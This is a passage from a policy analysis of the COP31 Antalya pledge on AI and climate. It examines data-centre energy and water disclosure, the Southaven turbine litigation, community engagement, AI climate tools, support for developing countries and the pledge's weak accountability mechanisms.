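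Security is a weaker objection to disclosing yearly totals. A saboteur might well want to know the layout of a site's power supply and backup generators, and a regulator should keep such details confidential, but the total electricity used in a year would hardly help. Operators can't hide the buildings either, because they show up in satellite images. Military sites are different, and the EU directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

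The strongest objection, at least to per-prompt figures, is that the methods are immature. If a regulator had required such figures in 2025, Google could honestly have reported either 0.10 or 0.24 Wh. A label can also mislead. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft EU rating for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment. A site with excellent cooling and wasteful servers could score better than it deserves. Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a statement from the technology trade group CCIA, added an objection about geography. A data centre in southern Spain will usually need more cooling than one in Finland, however well its owner runs it. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026),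 part of the Commission's answer is that the scheme should help people compare data centres in the same region.

None of this justifies withholding a site's metered electricity use, which can be reported without a new method. A sensible rule could start there, then require the energy used to train each large model. Figures per prompt could wait until assessors have tried L.1801 on more systems and regulators have set the boundary for what counts. ITU's *Closing the Gaps in Assessing AI’s Environmental Impact* (2026) similarly argues for replacing scattered estimates with measurements.

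The EU may soon go beyond disclosure. ManagEnergy reports that the Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards for data centres and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. The Commission can draw on three years of site reports to decide where to set the minimum.

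## Water, air and a say for local communities

With good disclosure, people who live beside a planned data centre can learn how much water and electricity it will use, but they gain no influence over the project. WRI complained in October that the pledge has no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres and no safeguards for water or air quality.

In the preamble, signatories note AI's growing demand for water and land. The examples under the first action include "energy and water efficiency", and item B2 lists water efficiency as something that guidelines or purchasing rules could cover. But the COP31 Presidency set no limit on water use in the main text or in items A1 to C1, and did not distinguish between dry and wet places. The pledge does not mention air quality ("low-emission energy" probably refers only to greenhouse gases), and it gives residents no role.

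### Why an efficient site can do more harm

**Water withdrawal** is the amount a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. **Water consumption** is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A data centre cooled by evaporation might withdraw 100 litres, lose 80 to the air and send 20 to the sewer. A power station cooled by river water might withdraw 100 litres and return 98, slightly warmer. Companies' "water use" figures are therefore hard to compare when the companies don't say which they mean.

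Evaporating about 1.5 litres of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would consume around 3.6 million litres a day. Most operators use less because they cool with outside air in mild weather. They usually express their water efficiency in litres per kilowatt-hour.

This ratio does not reflect how much water a place can spare. The table compares two hypothetical data centres, each using a constant 100 megawatts of electricity. The "basin" is the area that drains into one river system, and the existing uses include the flow needed to sustain the river.

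| | Efficient site, dry basin | Wasteful site, wet basin |
|---|---|---|
| Water consumed per kWh | 0.5 litres | 1.5 litres |
| Water consumed in a year | 0.44 million m³ | 1.31 million m³ |
| Basin's yearly supply | 20 million m³ | 2,000 million m³ |
| Existing uses | 19.8 million m³ | 200 million m³ |
| Spare water before the data centre | 0.2 million m³ | 1,800 million m³ |
| Spare water afterwards | Shortfall of 0.24 million m³ | 1,799 million m³ |

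The efficient site consumes a third as much water as the wasteful one, but it leaves its basin short by roughly the amount 5,000 people use at home. Farmers might have to leave fields unplanted, or the town might pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it. The wasteful site takes less than 0.1% of its basin's spare water. Yet only the efficient site's owner could present their site as an example of the pledge's first action.

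Specialists in life-cycle assessment correct for this by multiplying each litre by a scarcity factor. In AWARE, a widely used method, the factor runs from 0.1 in the wettest basins to 100 in the driest. With factors of 50 and 0.5 for the two invented basins, the efficient site would score about 33 times worse. But an assessor can follow ITU's L.1801 guidelines without covering water.

Bloomberg News found in 2025 that about two-thirds of the American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas that World Resources Institute maps show as having high water stress. Researchers at Cornell University estimated in *Nature Sustainability* later that year that AI servers in the United States could have a water footprint of 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year by 2030. They thought better siting and more efficient cooling could cut this by about half.

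Global totals are less informative. The UN warned in June that by 2030 data centres could use enough water to meet the basic needs of sub-Saharan Africa's 1.3 billion people, as Malay Mail's *UN chief demands tech giants ‘be honest’* (2026) reported. At 50 litres per person per day, that is about 24 billion cubic metres a year, or 0.6% of the fresh water withdrawn worldwide. The comparison conveys the scale, but water saved at a data centre in Oregon would not supply anyone in Africa.

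Saving water can also increase energy use. Suppose the owner of the dry-basin site switches to chillers that evaporate no water but raise its electricity use by 10%, or 88 gigawatt-hours a year. If the extra power comes from a plant that consumes a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, the switch saves 438,000 cubic metres a year at the site and uses 88,000 elsewhere. That is probably a good trade in a dry basin, but in the wet one it would add emissions for almost no benefit. The pledge's phrase "energy and water efficiency" gives no guidance on which to prefer.

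### Gas turbines in Southaven

Some developers cannot get a grid connection quickly enough, so they generate power on site. Gas turbines burn fuel so hot that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Catalytic equipment can remove most of the nitrogen oxides, but it costs money and takes time to install.

Backup diesel generators produce toxic particles too, and growing reliance on them has provoked a backlash in the United States, according to Health Policy Watch's *AI Energy and Water Consumption Compounds Climate and Pollution Crises*. They normally run only during tests and power cuts, so their yearly emissions can look small. But a large site may have dozens of them, and they could all run at once if a heatwave strains the grid on a day when the air is already polluted.

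The best-known dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Its Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the gas turbines that power it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would need no air permits, as Stan (2026) recounts in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months.

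The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that by April there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

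xAI replied that it had relied on the regulator's view, and that the US constitution does not allow citizen groups to bring such lawsuits under the Clean Air Act. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected both arguments as grounds for dismissing the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but held that the court was not bound by it and that the plant was not a mobile source. SpaceX has not commented publicly on the ruling. The case continues, and the court has yet to decide on any penalties.

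The emissions are also uncertain. The 1,700 tons is the plaintiffs' estimate of what the turbines could emit, while the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of over 5,000 tons. The higher figure is presumably based on more turbines, or dirtier ones.

The company has had more success with permanent turbines, which need permits. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 of them. Opponents challenged the decision before the same board, which upheld it after two days of testimony on 9 and 10 November, as Illan Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

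The state has been stricter about water. It alleges that a subsidiary began building a data centre in Southaven without water permits, and the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) reported that the company is cooperating to resolve the matter.

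The pledge's support for clean power indirectly protects air quality, because a data centre that actually runs on solar power and batteries doesn't need gas turbines nearby. This protection fails when a company relies on renewable energy certificates instead, because people living near the gas plant still breathe its exhaust.

The drafters could have known about this problem. In 2025, ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* recorded a call to consider air quality as well as carbon dioxide, and noted that data centres disproportionately affect marginalised communities.

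### What "engagement" could mean

WRI wants local communities to have "a genuine seat at the table from day one". This suggests more than an invitation to comment, but does not specify whether residents could stop a project. The accompanying table lists four degrees of engagement, from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What residents get | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The facts before anyone approves the project | An application that lists expected water use and generators |
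| Consultation | A chance to give their views, which the authority may reject | Non-binding votes in Illinois |
| Negotiated benefits | Enforceable promises on matters such as money, noise or water | A village's talks with a developer in Ashville, Ohio |
| Right to refuse | A vote or veto that can stop the project | Compulsory voter approval in Grove City, Ohio |

American developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may first hear of a project after the important decisions have been made in private. Consulting residents that late can change details such as landscaping, but probably not where the project gets its water.

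The American examples come from the local elections of 3 November 2026, two weeks before the pledge's launch. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026) found in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for industrial projects.

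CNBC described all 41 measures as restrictions, but Bonatesta shows that they were more varied:

- Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres. Five were full bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums. Two more required voter approval for certain large developments.
- Voters defeated 13 measures that would have favoured data centres. Seven of these were non-binding, and four concerned different plots of land in a single Ohio town.

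Nine of the 41 measures were not binding, so Mahoney (2026) overstates the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters in all the other contests banned construction or halted every planned facility.

The results are good evidence of conflict, but weaker evidence of what most Americans think. Mahoney reports that citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures. Many of the votes therefore took place where opponents had already organised. Ohio alone had 21 measures. Still, an October poll found that 71% of Ohio residents supported a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), so the opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. Voters' worries included water, noise, land and the strain on local grids, and canvassers in Florida also heard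 about utility bills.

Earlier engagement might have prevented the bans in many places, since residents can use a petition to prohibit a data centre more easily than to negotiate a quieter cooling system. But some residents do not want a better deal. In Ashville, the village had drawn up terms to guide its talks with the developer EdgeConneX, and voters rejected them.

### Whether siting belongs in a global pledge

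Defenders of the pledge could argue that national and local law should decide where data centres are built, and much of that is right. A worldwide limit on litres of water used per kilowatt-hour would have allowed the harmful site in the example above and ruled out the harmless one. Planning systems also differ between countries, and a company cannot give residents a legal veto that their country denies them.

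Local vetoes also have drawbacks. If organised towns refuse data centres, developers may go to places where people are poorer or have less political influence. A project refused in a wet river basin could move to a dry one. Residents who can block a data centre can often also block the wind farm or power line that would supply it with clean electricity.

But the pledge covers other subjects that depend on national and local law, such as grid costs and power supply. It can do so because it includes qualifications such as "national circumstances", which would have worked for a sentence about residents too.

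International agreements can also set procedures without choosing sites. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a UN treaty with more than 45 Parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, requires governments to let the public take part in certain environmental decisions while all options are still open. Governments must take due account of the result, but they can still approve a project despite objections. Türkiye has never joined the convention, which may have made Türkiye's drafters less inclined to borrow from it.

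A voluntary text can do something similar. In June 2026 the mayors of 36 cities backed a Global Urban Data Centres Pact, which calls for data centres "engaged with the local community", according to The National. Nicholas Reece, the Lord Mayor of Melbourne, said in C40 Cities' *Mayors from around the world unite* that communities "should be involved in decisions that affect them". Such a commitment was easier for mayors, who often control planning permission, than for national governments or cloud companies. But cities can also sign the Antalya pledge.

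Southaven shows why existing law alone may not be enough. The state exempted the turbines, and a vote in Memphis could not have bound Mississippi. When the NAACP sued under federal law, the US Justice Department tried and failed to end the case. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such lawsuits "often a last resort" for communities. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in the argument, but the order of events supports it, because the turbines were running long before a judge considered whether they needed permits.

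The first action could have included one more example, such as "publishing a site's expected water consumption and on-site generators before seeking permission, and answering residents' comments in writing". Governments would have kept their power over siting, and any signatory could still have ignored the addition because it would have been only an example.

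## AI for climate action, and access for developing countries

The pledge's first three actions deal mainly with the harm AI does. In the fourth, signatories commit to increasing support for AI that helps the climate, particularly in developing countries. The COP31 Presidency suggests uses ranging from running power grids to warning people of disasters, but gives no funding figure.

Support can be "financial, technical and in-kind", and also "concessional", which means a grant or a loan on easier terms than a bank would offer. A cloud company could act on this part of the pledge by donating computing time instead of money.

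### Climate tools and AI in general

A flood-forecasting model is AI for climate action because its purpose is to protect people from extreme weather. Most AI, including advertising systems, image generators and office chatbots, has no such purpose. These systems may be useful, but their growth does not by itself help the climate. Companies sometimes defend the growth of the whole industry by pointing to a few climate tools.

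In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report that campaign groups published in February 2026, the analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits. Only about a quarter of the claims cited academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Most of the claims concerned older and smaller kinds of machine learning, not the large generative models behind the boom in data centres. One popular figure, that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, comes from a 2021 text by Boston Consulting Group, which based it on its experience with clients.

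Joshi's sponsors oppose the industry's expansion, but his distinction is sound, though not always clear-cut. AllAfrica reported that a team at the United Nations University used AI to analyse 1,600 disaster-management documents and identify where countries need help with climate damage. Chatbot-style models are good at this sort of reading. Climate tools also benefit from chips and software that companies developed for other purposes. That is a reason to value some general progress in AI, but it doesn't justify any particular data centre.

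### Floods, methane and power lines

Hydrologists usually adjust a flood model to each river using years of gauge measurements, but many rivers in poor countries have no gauge. Google researchers instead trained a single model on records from 5,680 gauges around the world and data on weather, soil and terrain. The model learned how different kinds of river basin respond to rain, so it can make forecasts for similar basins that have no gauge.

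Nearing and colleagues tested the model in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), using gauges whose records they had left out of training. They counted both missed floods and false alarms. The model's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of GloFAS, the EU's global flood system, and the gains brought forecasts in Africa closer to the quality of those in Europe.

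This is good evidence of better forecasts, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer people died or lost their homes. Those outcomes also depend on whether warnings reach people and whether they have somewhere to go.

**Methane detection** has a clearer link to emissions. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so a large leak from a well or pipeline can show up as a faint plume in satellite images. Clouds, water and bright soil can look like plumes too. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses the MARS-S2L model to pick out likely plumes, and analysts check them before UNEP alerts the government or company responsible.

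*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (2025) reports that the model found 78% of plumes at 697 sites that were not in its training data, with a false positive rate of 8%. The analysts' check is essential at that rate. If 50 of 1,000 images contained a plume, the model would find 39 of them and also flag about 76 of the 950 images without one, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

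The system had led to 1,015 notifications in 20 countries and the permanent repair of six persistent leaks. Some notifications concern the same site, so the success rate can't be calculated from these two figures. But UNEP reported in 2025 that governments and companies had answered only about 12% of its methane alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. AI has made leaks much easier to find, and the main obstacle now is getting governments and companies to fix them.

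AI can help grid operators send more electricity through existing lines. A line heats up and sags as it carries more current, so operators traditionally set a limit that would be safe on a hot, windless day. Software can use sensors and local weather forecasts to estimate the real limit hour by hour, so operators can send more current when wind cools the line. The IEA estimates that such methods could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide.

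That is an estimate of potential, whereas the flood and methane models have been tested. The effect on emissions also depends on what the line carries, which could be wind power that would otherwise be wasted or electricity from a coal plant. Haque (2026), in *Electrification of Industry and Responsible AI are Essential Climate Priorities*, adds that data centres can help manage energy systems. For example, an operator could pause training a model for a few hours when the grid is short of power.

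### What the global estimates assume

Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said at COP31 that wider use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *COP31'de Yapay Zeka Destekli Temiz Teknolojiler Girişimi Lansmanı yapıldı* (2026). He also cited the figure of 175 gigawatts. Both figures match those in the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, which was probably his source.

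The IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes comes from its Widespread Adoption Case, which is a scenario and not a forecast. The agency assumed that industry, transport and buildings adopt existing AI applications, and it left out any scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring. The savings would equal around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. But the IEA warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal without it.

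Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, and his co-authors reached a higher estimate in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They calculated that AI could reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in only three areas:

| Area | How AI would help | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | More output from wind and solar farms, and better-run grids | about 1.8 |
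| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins that taste better and win over more consumers | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More shared travel and cheaper electric vehicles | 0.5–0.6 |

The food estimate accounts for nearly all of the range. It depends on AI helping companies develop convincing substitutes for meat and milk, and on very large numbers of people choosing to eat them within ten years. Without food, the total is about 2.3 billion tonnes. This is still higher than the IEA's figure, as expected, because Stern and colleagues also assume that AI speeds up the adoption of clean technologies, while the IEA looks at narrower efficiency gains.

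Stern and colleagues estimate the extra emissions from AI and data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year. This is less than their lowest estimate of the emissions AI would save, so on their assumptions AI would reduce emissions overall.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the footprint

The result is much less certain under different assumptions about uptake. The IEA expects data centres to emit around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. If *u* is the share of the potential savings estimated by the IEA that people achieve, and *r* is the share of those achieved savings lost to rebound effects (extra consumption caused by greater efficiency), the net saving in millions of tonnes is 1,400 × *u* × (1 − *r*) − 350.

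| Share of potential achieved | Net saving without rebound (million tonnes) | Net saving with a 30% rebound (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,050 | 630 |
| 50% | 350 | 140 |
| 25% | 0 | −105 |
| 10% | −210 | −252 |

To cancel out the emissions of all data centres, AI would have to deliver a quarter of the potential if there were no rebound, and about 36% with a 30% rebound. The 30% is only an illustration, because rebound effects vary widely between activities.

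Suppose a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes and burns 10% less fuel per parcel. It lowers its prices, and customers order 4% more parcels. Its total fuel use falls by 6.4% instead of 10%. If orders rose by more than about 11%, the company would burn more fuel than before. Self-driving cars could have a similar effect if people used them instead of trains and buses.

The oil industry also uses AI, and was among the first to adopt it, mostly to find deposits, plan drilling and predict when equipment will fail. In 2019, Microsoft announced that its technology could help ExxonMobil raise production in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. If all of that were oil, burning it would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, since some of the oil would displace other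 producers' output. AI can also help these companies find methane leaks. Still, a full account of AI's effect on the climate would have to include the emissions from any additional oil and gas it helps produce.

Comparing AI's total savings with its total emissions credits the whole industry with savings that come from a small part of it. The flood and methane models need far less computing than a large chatbot, so their benefits could easily exceed their own footprint. But building another data centre to generate video leads to no additional methane repairs. Even if the total savings exceeded the total emissions, it would still make sense to cut the emissions that bring no climate benefit.

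Proponents are right that AI's potential is large compared with the electricity it uses, and that caution could delay useful tools. The critics are more convincing about the evidence, because the large global figures are projections, while measured results so far come from individual projects. ITU has assembled 150 real-world cases of digital climate solutions from 104 countries for a stocktake of whether the savings hold after counting the technology's own footprint. More such studies would help. At the launch of the pledge, the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that "AI's benefits must outweigh its growing costs" and that the benefits must reach every country, according to Sustainability Online's *Framework launched to 'make AI part of the climate solution'* (2026).

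### What developing countries lack

Computing capacity is very unevenly distributed. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, mostly in the northern hemisphere, had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations could use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that year that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a sample of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%.

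A country without its own AI data centre can still use a climate model. Its weather service can rent computing capacity abroad, and many finished models run on a single machine. But renting is expensive for a small agency. Renting eight advanced chips continuously at $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year, usually payable in foreign currency. The UN Development Programme reported in 2024 that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power they needed.

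A local data centre gives a government more control over its data and leaves it less exposed if a foreign company raises prices or withdraws a service. It also costs far more and could compete for scarce electricity in a country with regular blackouts. For most climate uses, subsidised access to computers elsewhere probably brings more benefit per dollar. A regional centre shared by several countries might be a reasonable compromise.

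A lack of data can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. According to a 2023 count based on the World Meteorological Organization's records, Africa had 37 weather radars and Europe had 345, although Africa has a larger population and about three times the area. A forecaster with free computing time but no local measurements can't easily check whether a model works in her district. The money for computing might be better spent on rain gauges and staff to maintain them.

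The signatories acknowledge most of this in the preamble. The fourth action is broad enough to cover a rain gauge, a training course or a donated server. Whoever gives the support chooses its form, so a cloud company is likely to offer what it already sells. Cloud credits can help a research team start work, but they usually expire and can't be used for salaries.

### The UN initiative and the AI Climate Institute

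The UN climate convention's Technology Mechanism already has a programme in this area, the AI for Climate Action initiative. The mechanism's Technology Executive Committee advises on policy, and its Climate Technology Centre and Network arranges technical help when a developing country asks for it. These two bodies, which make up the mechanism, started the initiative in 2023. Governments at COP28 asked them to pay special attention to countries' capacity to use AI, above all in the least developed countries and small island states.

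The initiative's work has consisted mainly of research, events and competitions. The committee has published a technical paper on using AI to cut emissions and adapt to climate change in developing countries. It also set up an award with South Korea's development agency, which a project on AI-assisted irrigation in Laos won in 2025. These activities can spread knowledge and publicize small projects, but the mechanism does not appear to have published any measured effect on emissions or disaster losses. The initiative also does not seem to have a large fund of its own. The Climate Technology Centre and Network relies heavily on voluntary contributions, which limits how many requests it can meet.

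The AI Climate Institute is newer and focuses on skills. ITU and its partners announced it at COP30 in Belém on 11 November 2025, after a five-day pilot workshop there in October. The partners at the time included Brazil's communications ministry, UNESCO and Climate Change AI, a network of researchers. They presented a plan to train people across developing countries in 2026 and 2027, and a project to create an open online library of teaching materials.

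ITU gave no budget for the institute. The announcement was partly meant to find partners among governments, development banks, philanthropies and companies, which suggests that much of the funding was still missing. The pilot workshop is the institute's only clearly documented result so far. Training is a sensible place to start, since it costs little and governments can select it as item C1 of the pledge, but a week's course won't by itself lead to a working flood-warning service.

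ITU's partners announced a separate Green Digital Action Hub, based in Brazil, at the same summit. According to UNITAR's *New global nerve centre will harness digital technology for climate action*, the hub is meant to let governments, industry and others work together on digital technology for the climate. Including the Technology Mechanism's initiative and the institute, governments can now seek help with AI from at least three places. More money for one of them might be more useful than a fourth programme.

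### The AI-Enabled Cleantech Initiative

Türkiye also launched the AI-Enabled Cleantech Initiative on the same day as the pledge. It is an international platform to introduce developers of clean technology to industrial partners and investors. Kacır said it would make pilot projects easier, demonstrate measurable environmental benefits and help successful projects expand, Anadolu Ajansı reported. THISDAY's *COP31 Launches AI Pledge, Green Industrialisation Drive to Advance Climate Action* (2026) similarly describes it as a way to move promising inventions beyond the pilot stage.

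A factory owner may not want to be the first to let new software control a furnace, and an investor may wait for proof that it works. A well-measured pilot can help with both problems. Kacır named no fund for the initiative, but he invited others to cooperate on finance, technology and expertise.

Türkiye's own AI plan sets a target for industrial pilots of at least a 10% improvement in productivity or quality, according to Anadolu Ajansı. A factory that made 10% more goods with the same process could meet that target and emit more, so the Cleantech Initiative would need to measure energy use or emissions as well.

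### Whether anyone attached money

No signatory is publicly known to have committed money under the Antalya pledge. Kacır announced 271 commitments at the launch without giving a value for any of them, and ITU announced no funding either. Some signatories may still have promised financial support without publicising an amount. The $10 billion of investment that Türkiye hopes to attract is for its own AI industry, not for supporting other countries.

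WRI called this part of the pledge "noteworthy if backed with real funds". That condition is fair but hard to meet, because most of the rich countries that give large amounts of aid did not sign, and the small countries that did may be more likely to need support than to provide it. South Korea and Alibaba are the most obvious candidates to provide support first, since South Korea has a development agency that already works on AI and climate, and Alibaba could offer computing capacity.

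The wider outlook for climate finance is poor. Governments agreed at COP29 to mobilise $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, but development aid then had its largest annual fall on record, as Murat Kurum, the President of COP31, said in *'London Climate Action Week' Kicks Off*. At COP31, the Solomon Islands was the first to promise money to the Green Climate Fund, and few richer governments had followed by 16 November, allAfrica reported. New money for AI could easily come out of budgets for sea walls or clean cooking.

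The World Bank backed an earlier declaration, the 2024 Declaration on Green Digital Action. When the COP29 Presidency launched it, the bank said that its green digital investments had tripled to $700 million in the previous year and that it would expand them to help countries carry out the declaration, according to eTrade for all's *COP29 Digitalisation Day 'hardwires' the digital technology sector for climate action*. The $700 million came before the declaration, and the bank gave no figure for the expansion.

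Türkiye also presented a facility for green industry in the least developed countries on 12 November. THISDAY reports that it will help them prepare projects, find suitable technology and connect with existing sources of finance. This could help a government that struggles with long funding applications, but it does not add new funding. The pledge's fourth action would do so only if a signatory named a sum that it had not already promised elsewhere, and said whether it was offering grants, loans or credits for its own services.

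## Whether the pledge can hold signatories to account

Nobody has the formal job of reporting when a signatory fails to carry out one of the pledge's four actions, for example by never paying money it promised under the fourth. This is the main complaint in a statement by Evan Tachovsky, WRI's chief data and AI officer, which the institute issued on 27 October 2026.

Tachovsky welcomed that the pledge addresses both the benefits of AI and the strain that data centres put on electricity, water and communities. Tachovsky wrote that the text gives countries and companies "a starting point" for cooperation, and that its support for AI in developing countries is noteworthy if it is funded. But the pledge "lacks the accountability mechanisms" to move countries and companies onto a better path. It also includes no commitment to involve communities and no safeguards for water and air.

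Tachovsky asked for four "guardrails":

- Data centres run on clean energy.
- Full disclosure is mandatory, including of AI companies' energy and water use.
- Companies pay for their own grid upgrades.
- Local communities have a real say from the beginning.

A voluntary declaration could not have delivered all of this. A company can publish its own figures and pay for its own power line, but only a government can require the company's competitors to do the same. The guardrails are therefore mostly proposals for national law. Governments could have pledged to pass such laws, and item B1 comes close to such a pledge for clean power. On disclosure, however, governments would only request data under item A1.

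### The argument in four steps

Tachovsky's statement is short and leaves some of the reasoning unstated. A fair reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's present course is harmful enough that countries and companies need to change it.
2. The pledge has no mechanism for holding them to a better one.
3. Without such a mechanism, most of them will do little more than they had already planned.
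4. Therefore, governments and companies should adopt the guardrails, and the first stocktake should add real accountability.

The first premise is well supported if it refers to how fast data centres' electricity demand is growing, but less so if it refers to the sector's share of emissions, which is still small. People who expect AI to save more carbon than it emits might reject the premise, though even they have no reason to want the emissions.

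Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a mechanism. The pledge has a yearly stocktake, so there is some follow-up.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Tachovsky offers no evidence for it in the statement. It is a claim about how governments and companies behave, and it can be tested against earlier pledges.

The conclusion combines two different remedies. A law requiring companies to pay for grid upgrades would bind them whether or not they had signed the pledge, but it would not make signatories more accountable for what they pledged. Of the four guardrails, only disclosure would directly help outsiders check what signatories have done. The stocktake is easier to strengthen than the pledge's text because the signatories left the stocktake's format almost entirely open.

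### Five parts of accountability

Accountability has five parts: a definite duty, a baseline and deadline, a report, an outside judge and a consequence. Taxation has all five. A taxpayer owes a definite sum for a particular year by a particular date, files a return that the tax office checks, and pays a penalty if she has cheated. The system would work much less well if she could choose the year or check her own return.

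The table applies the five parts to the pledge's four actions and to item A2. Under A2, a government begins to compile and publish a national inventory of the energy use and emissions of information and communication technology.

| Part | The four actions | Item A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definite duty | No. The actions are general and the specific measures are examples | Mostly. The government begins an inventory and publishes it |
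| Baseline and deadline | Neither | No deadline. A baseline hardly matters, since the inventory either exists or does not |
| Report | An invitation to review collective progress | Yes. The inventory is a public report |
| Outside judge | None with power to rule on a signatory | None, but anyone can look for the inventory |
| Consequence | None in the text | None in the text |

A2 does better because publishing something is the whole point of it. Its main weakness is the missing date.

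A government could fix this on its own, for example by announcing that its first inventory will cover 2027, that it will publish the inventory by June 2028, and that its national audit office will check the figures. The only consequence of failure might be an embarrassing audit, but that is more than any signatory faces under the main text.

Voluntary schemes can impose consequences other than fines. Members of the Open Government Partnership, a group of governments that make promises about transparency, publish action plans, which the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism assesses. In 2016 the partnership's steering committee declared Türkiye inactive because its government had not delivered a new plan. Open Government Partnership (2023) suggests that other international initiatives could borrow from this "pledge-and-review" process. The partnership has an obvious interest in recommending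 its own model, but the Turkish case shows that a voluntary scheme can respond when a member stops taking part.

### What the stocktakes involve

The main channel for the pledge's follow-up is Green Digital Action, which ITU convenes and launched with more than 50 organisations at COP28 in 2023. In the text the COP31 Presidency released, signatories invite cooperation through it to "progressively review and showcase progress", including on the annex items. There should be four stocktakes, one at each COP from COP32 until 2030.

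The text combines reviewing progress with showcasing it, without giving either priority. A company showcasing its progress can present its best data centre, while a reviewer would want to see all of them, or at least choose which ones to look at. Signatories may also use the same occasions to share experience, work on methods and identify standards, so a stocktake could easily become a series of presentations rather than a review.

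ITU describes the arrangement in stronger terms, writing in its launch announcement that yearly tracking at the COPs would continue through 2030, "ensuring accountability and momentum". Its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said the pledge's real test would be implementation. allAfrica reported that ITU had committed to tracking progress and holding participants accountable.

These statements go beyond the text in two ways. ITU presents tracking as certain, but the signatories agreed only to an invitation to take stock. ITU also describes participants as accountable, while the agreed review covers their collective progress. Tracking alone would not be enough, because ITU could record every year until 2030 that a company had done nothing, and the company would still have broken no definite duty. ITU also refers to "measurable actions", but signatories can choose actions that nobody can measure.

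ITU could still make its version at least partly true by sending each signatory the same questionnaire and publishing the answers by name. Nothing in the text prevents this. ITU already does similar work with the World Benchmarking Alliance in *Greening Digital Companies*, which compares the emissions and climate targets of 200 technology companies.

Independence would be harder to achieve. ITU's members include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, and some of them have probably signed the pledge. An agency that wants more signatories, above all the American technology companies, also has a reason not to embarrass the existing ones. ITU could reduce this problem by collecting the data itself and asking an outside research group to assess it.

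### How a group result can hide a failure

Suppose that four companies sign the pledge and report only their combined figures. In 2026 each gets half of its electricity from clean sources.

| | Total use in 2026 (GWh) | Clean in 2026 (GWh) | Total use in 2028 (GWh) | Clean in 2028 (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company W | 400 | 200 | 400 | 320 |
| Company X | 300 | 150 | 300 | 240 |
| Company Y | 200 | 100 | 200 | 160 |
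| Company Z | 100 | 50 | 200 | 40 |
| All four | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,100 | 760 (69%) |

The combined figures in the last row don't show that Company Z has gone backwards. Its clean share has fallen from 50% to 20%, and it uses more than three times as much unclean electricity as before. The group's clean share has still risen by 19 percentage points, and its use of unclean electricity has fallen by a third. Those results would look excellent at a stocktake, and Z could truthfully say that it belongs to a group making rapid progress.

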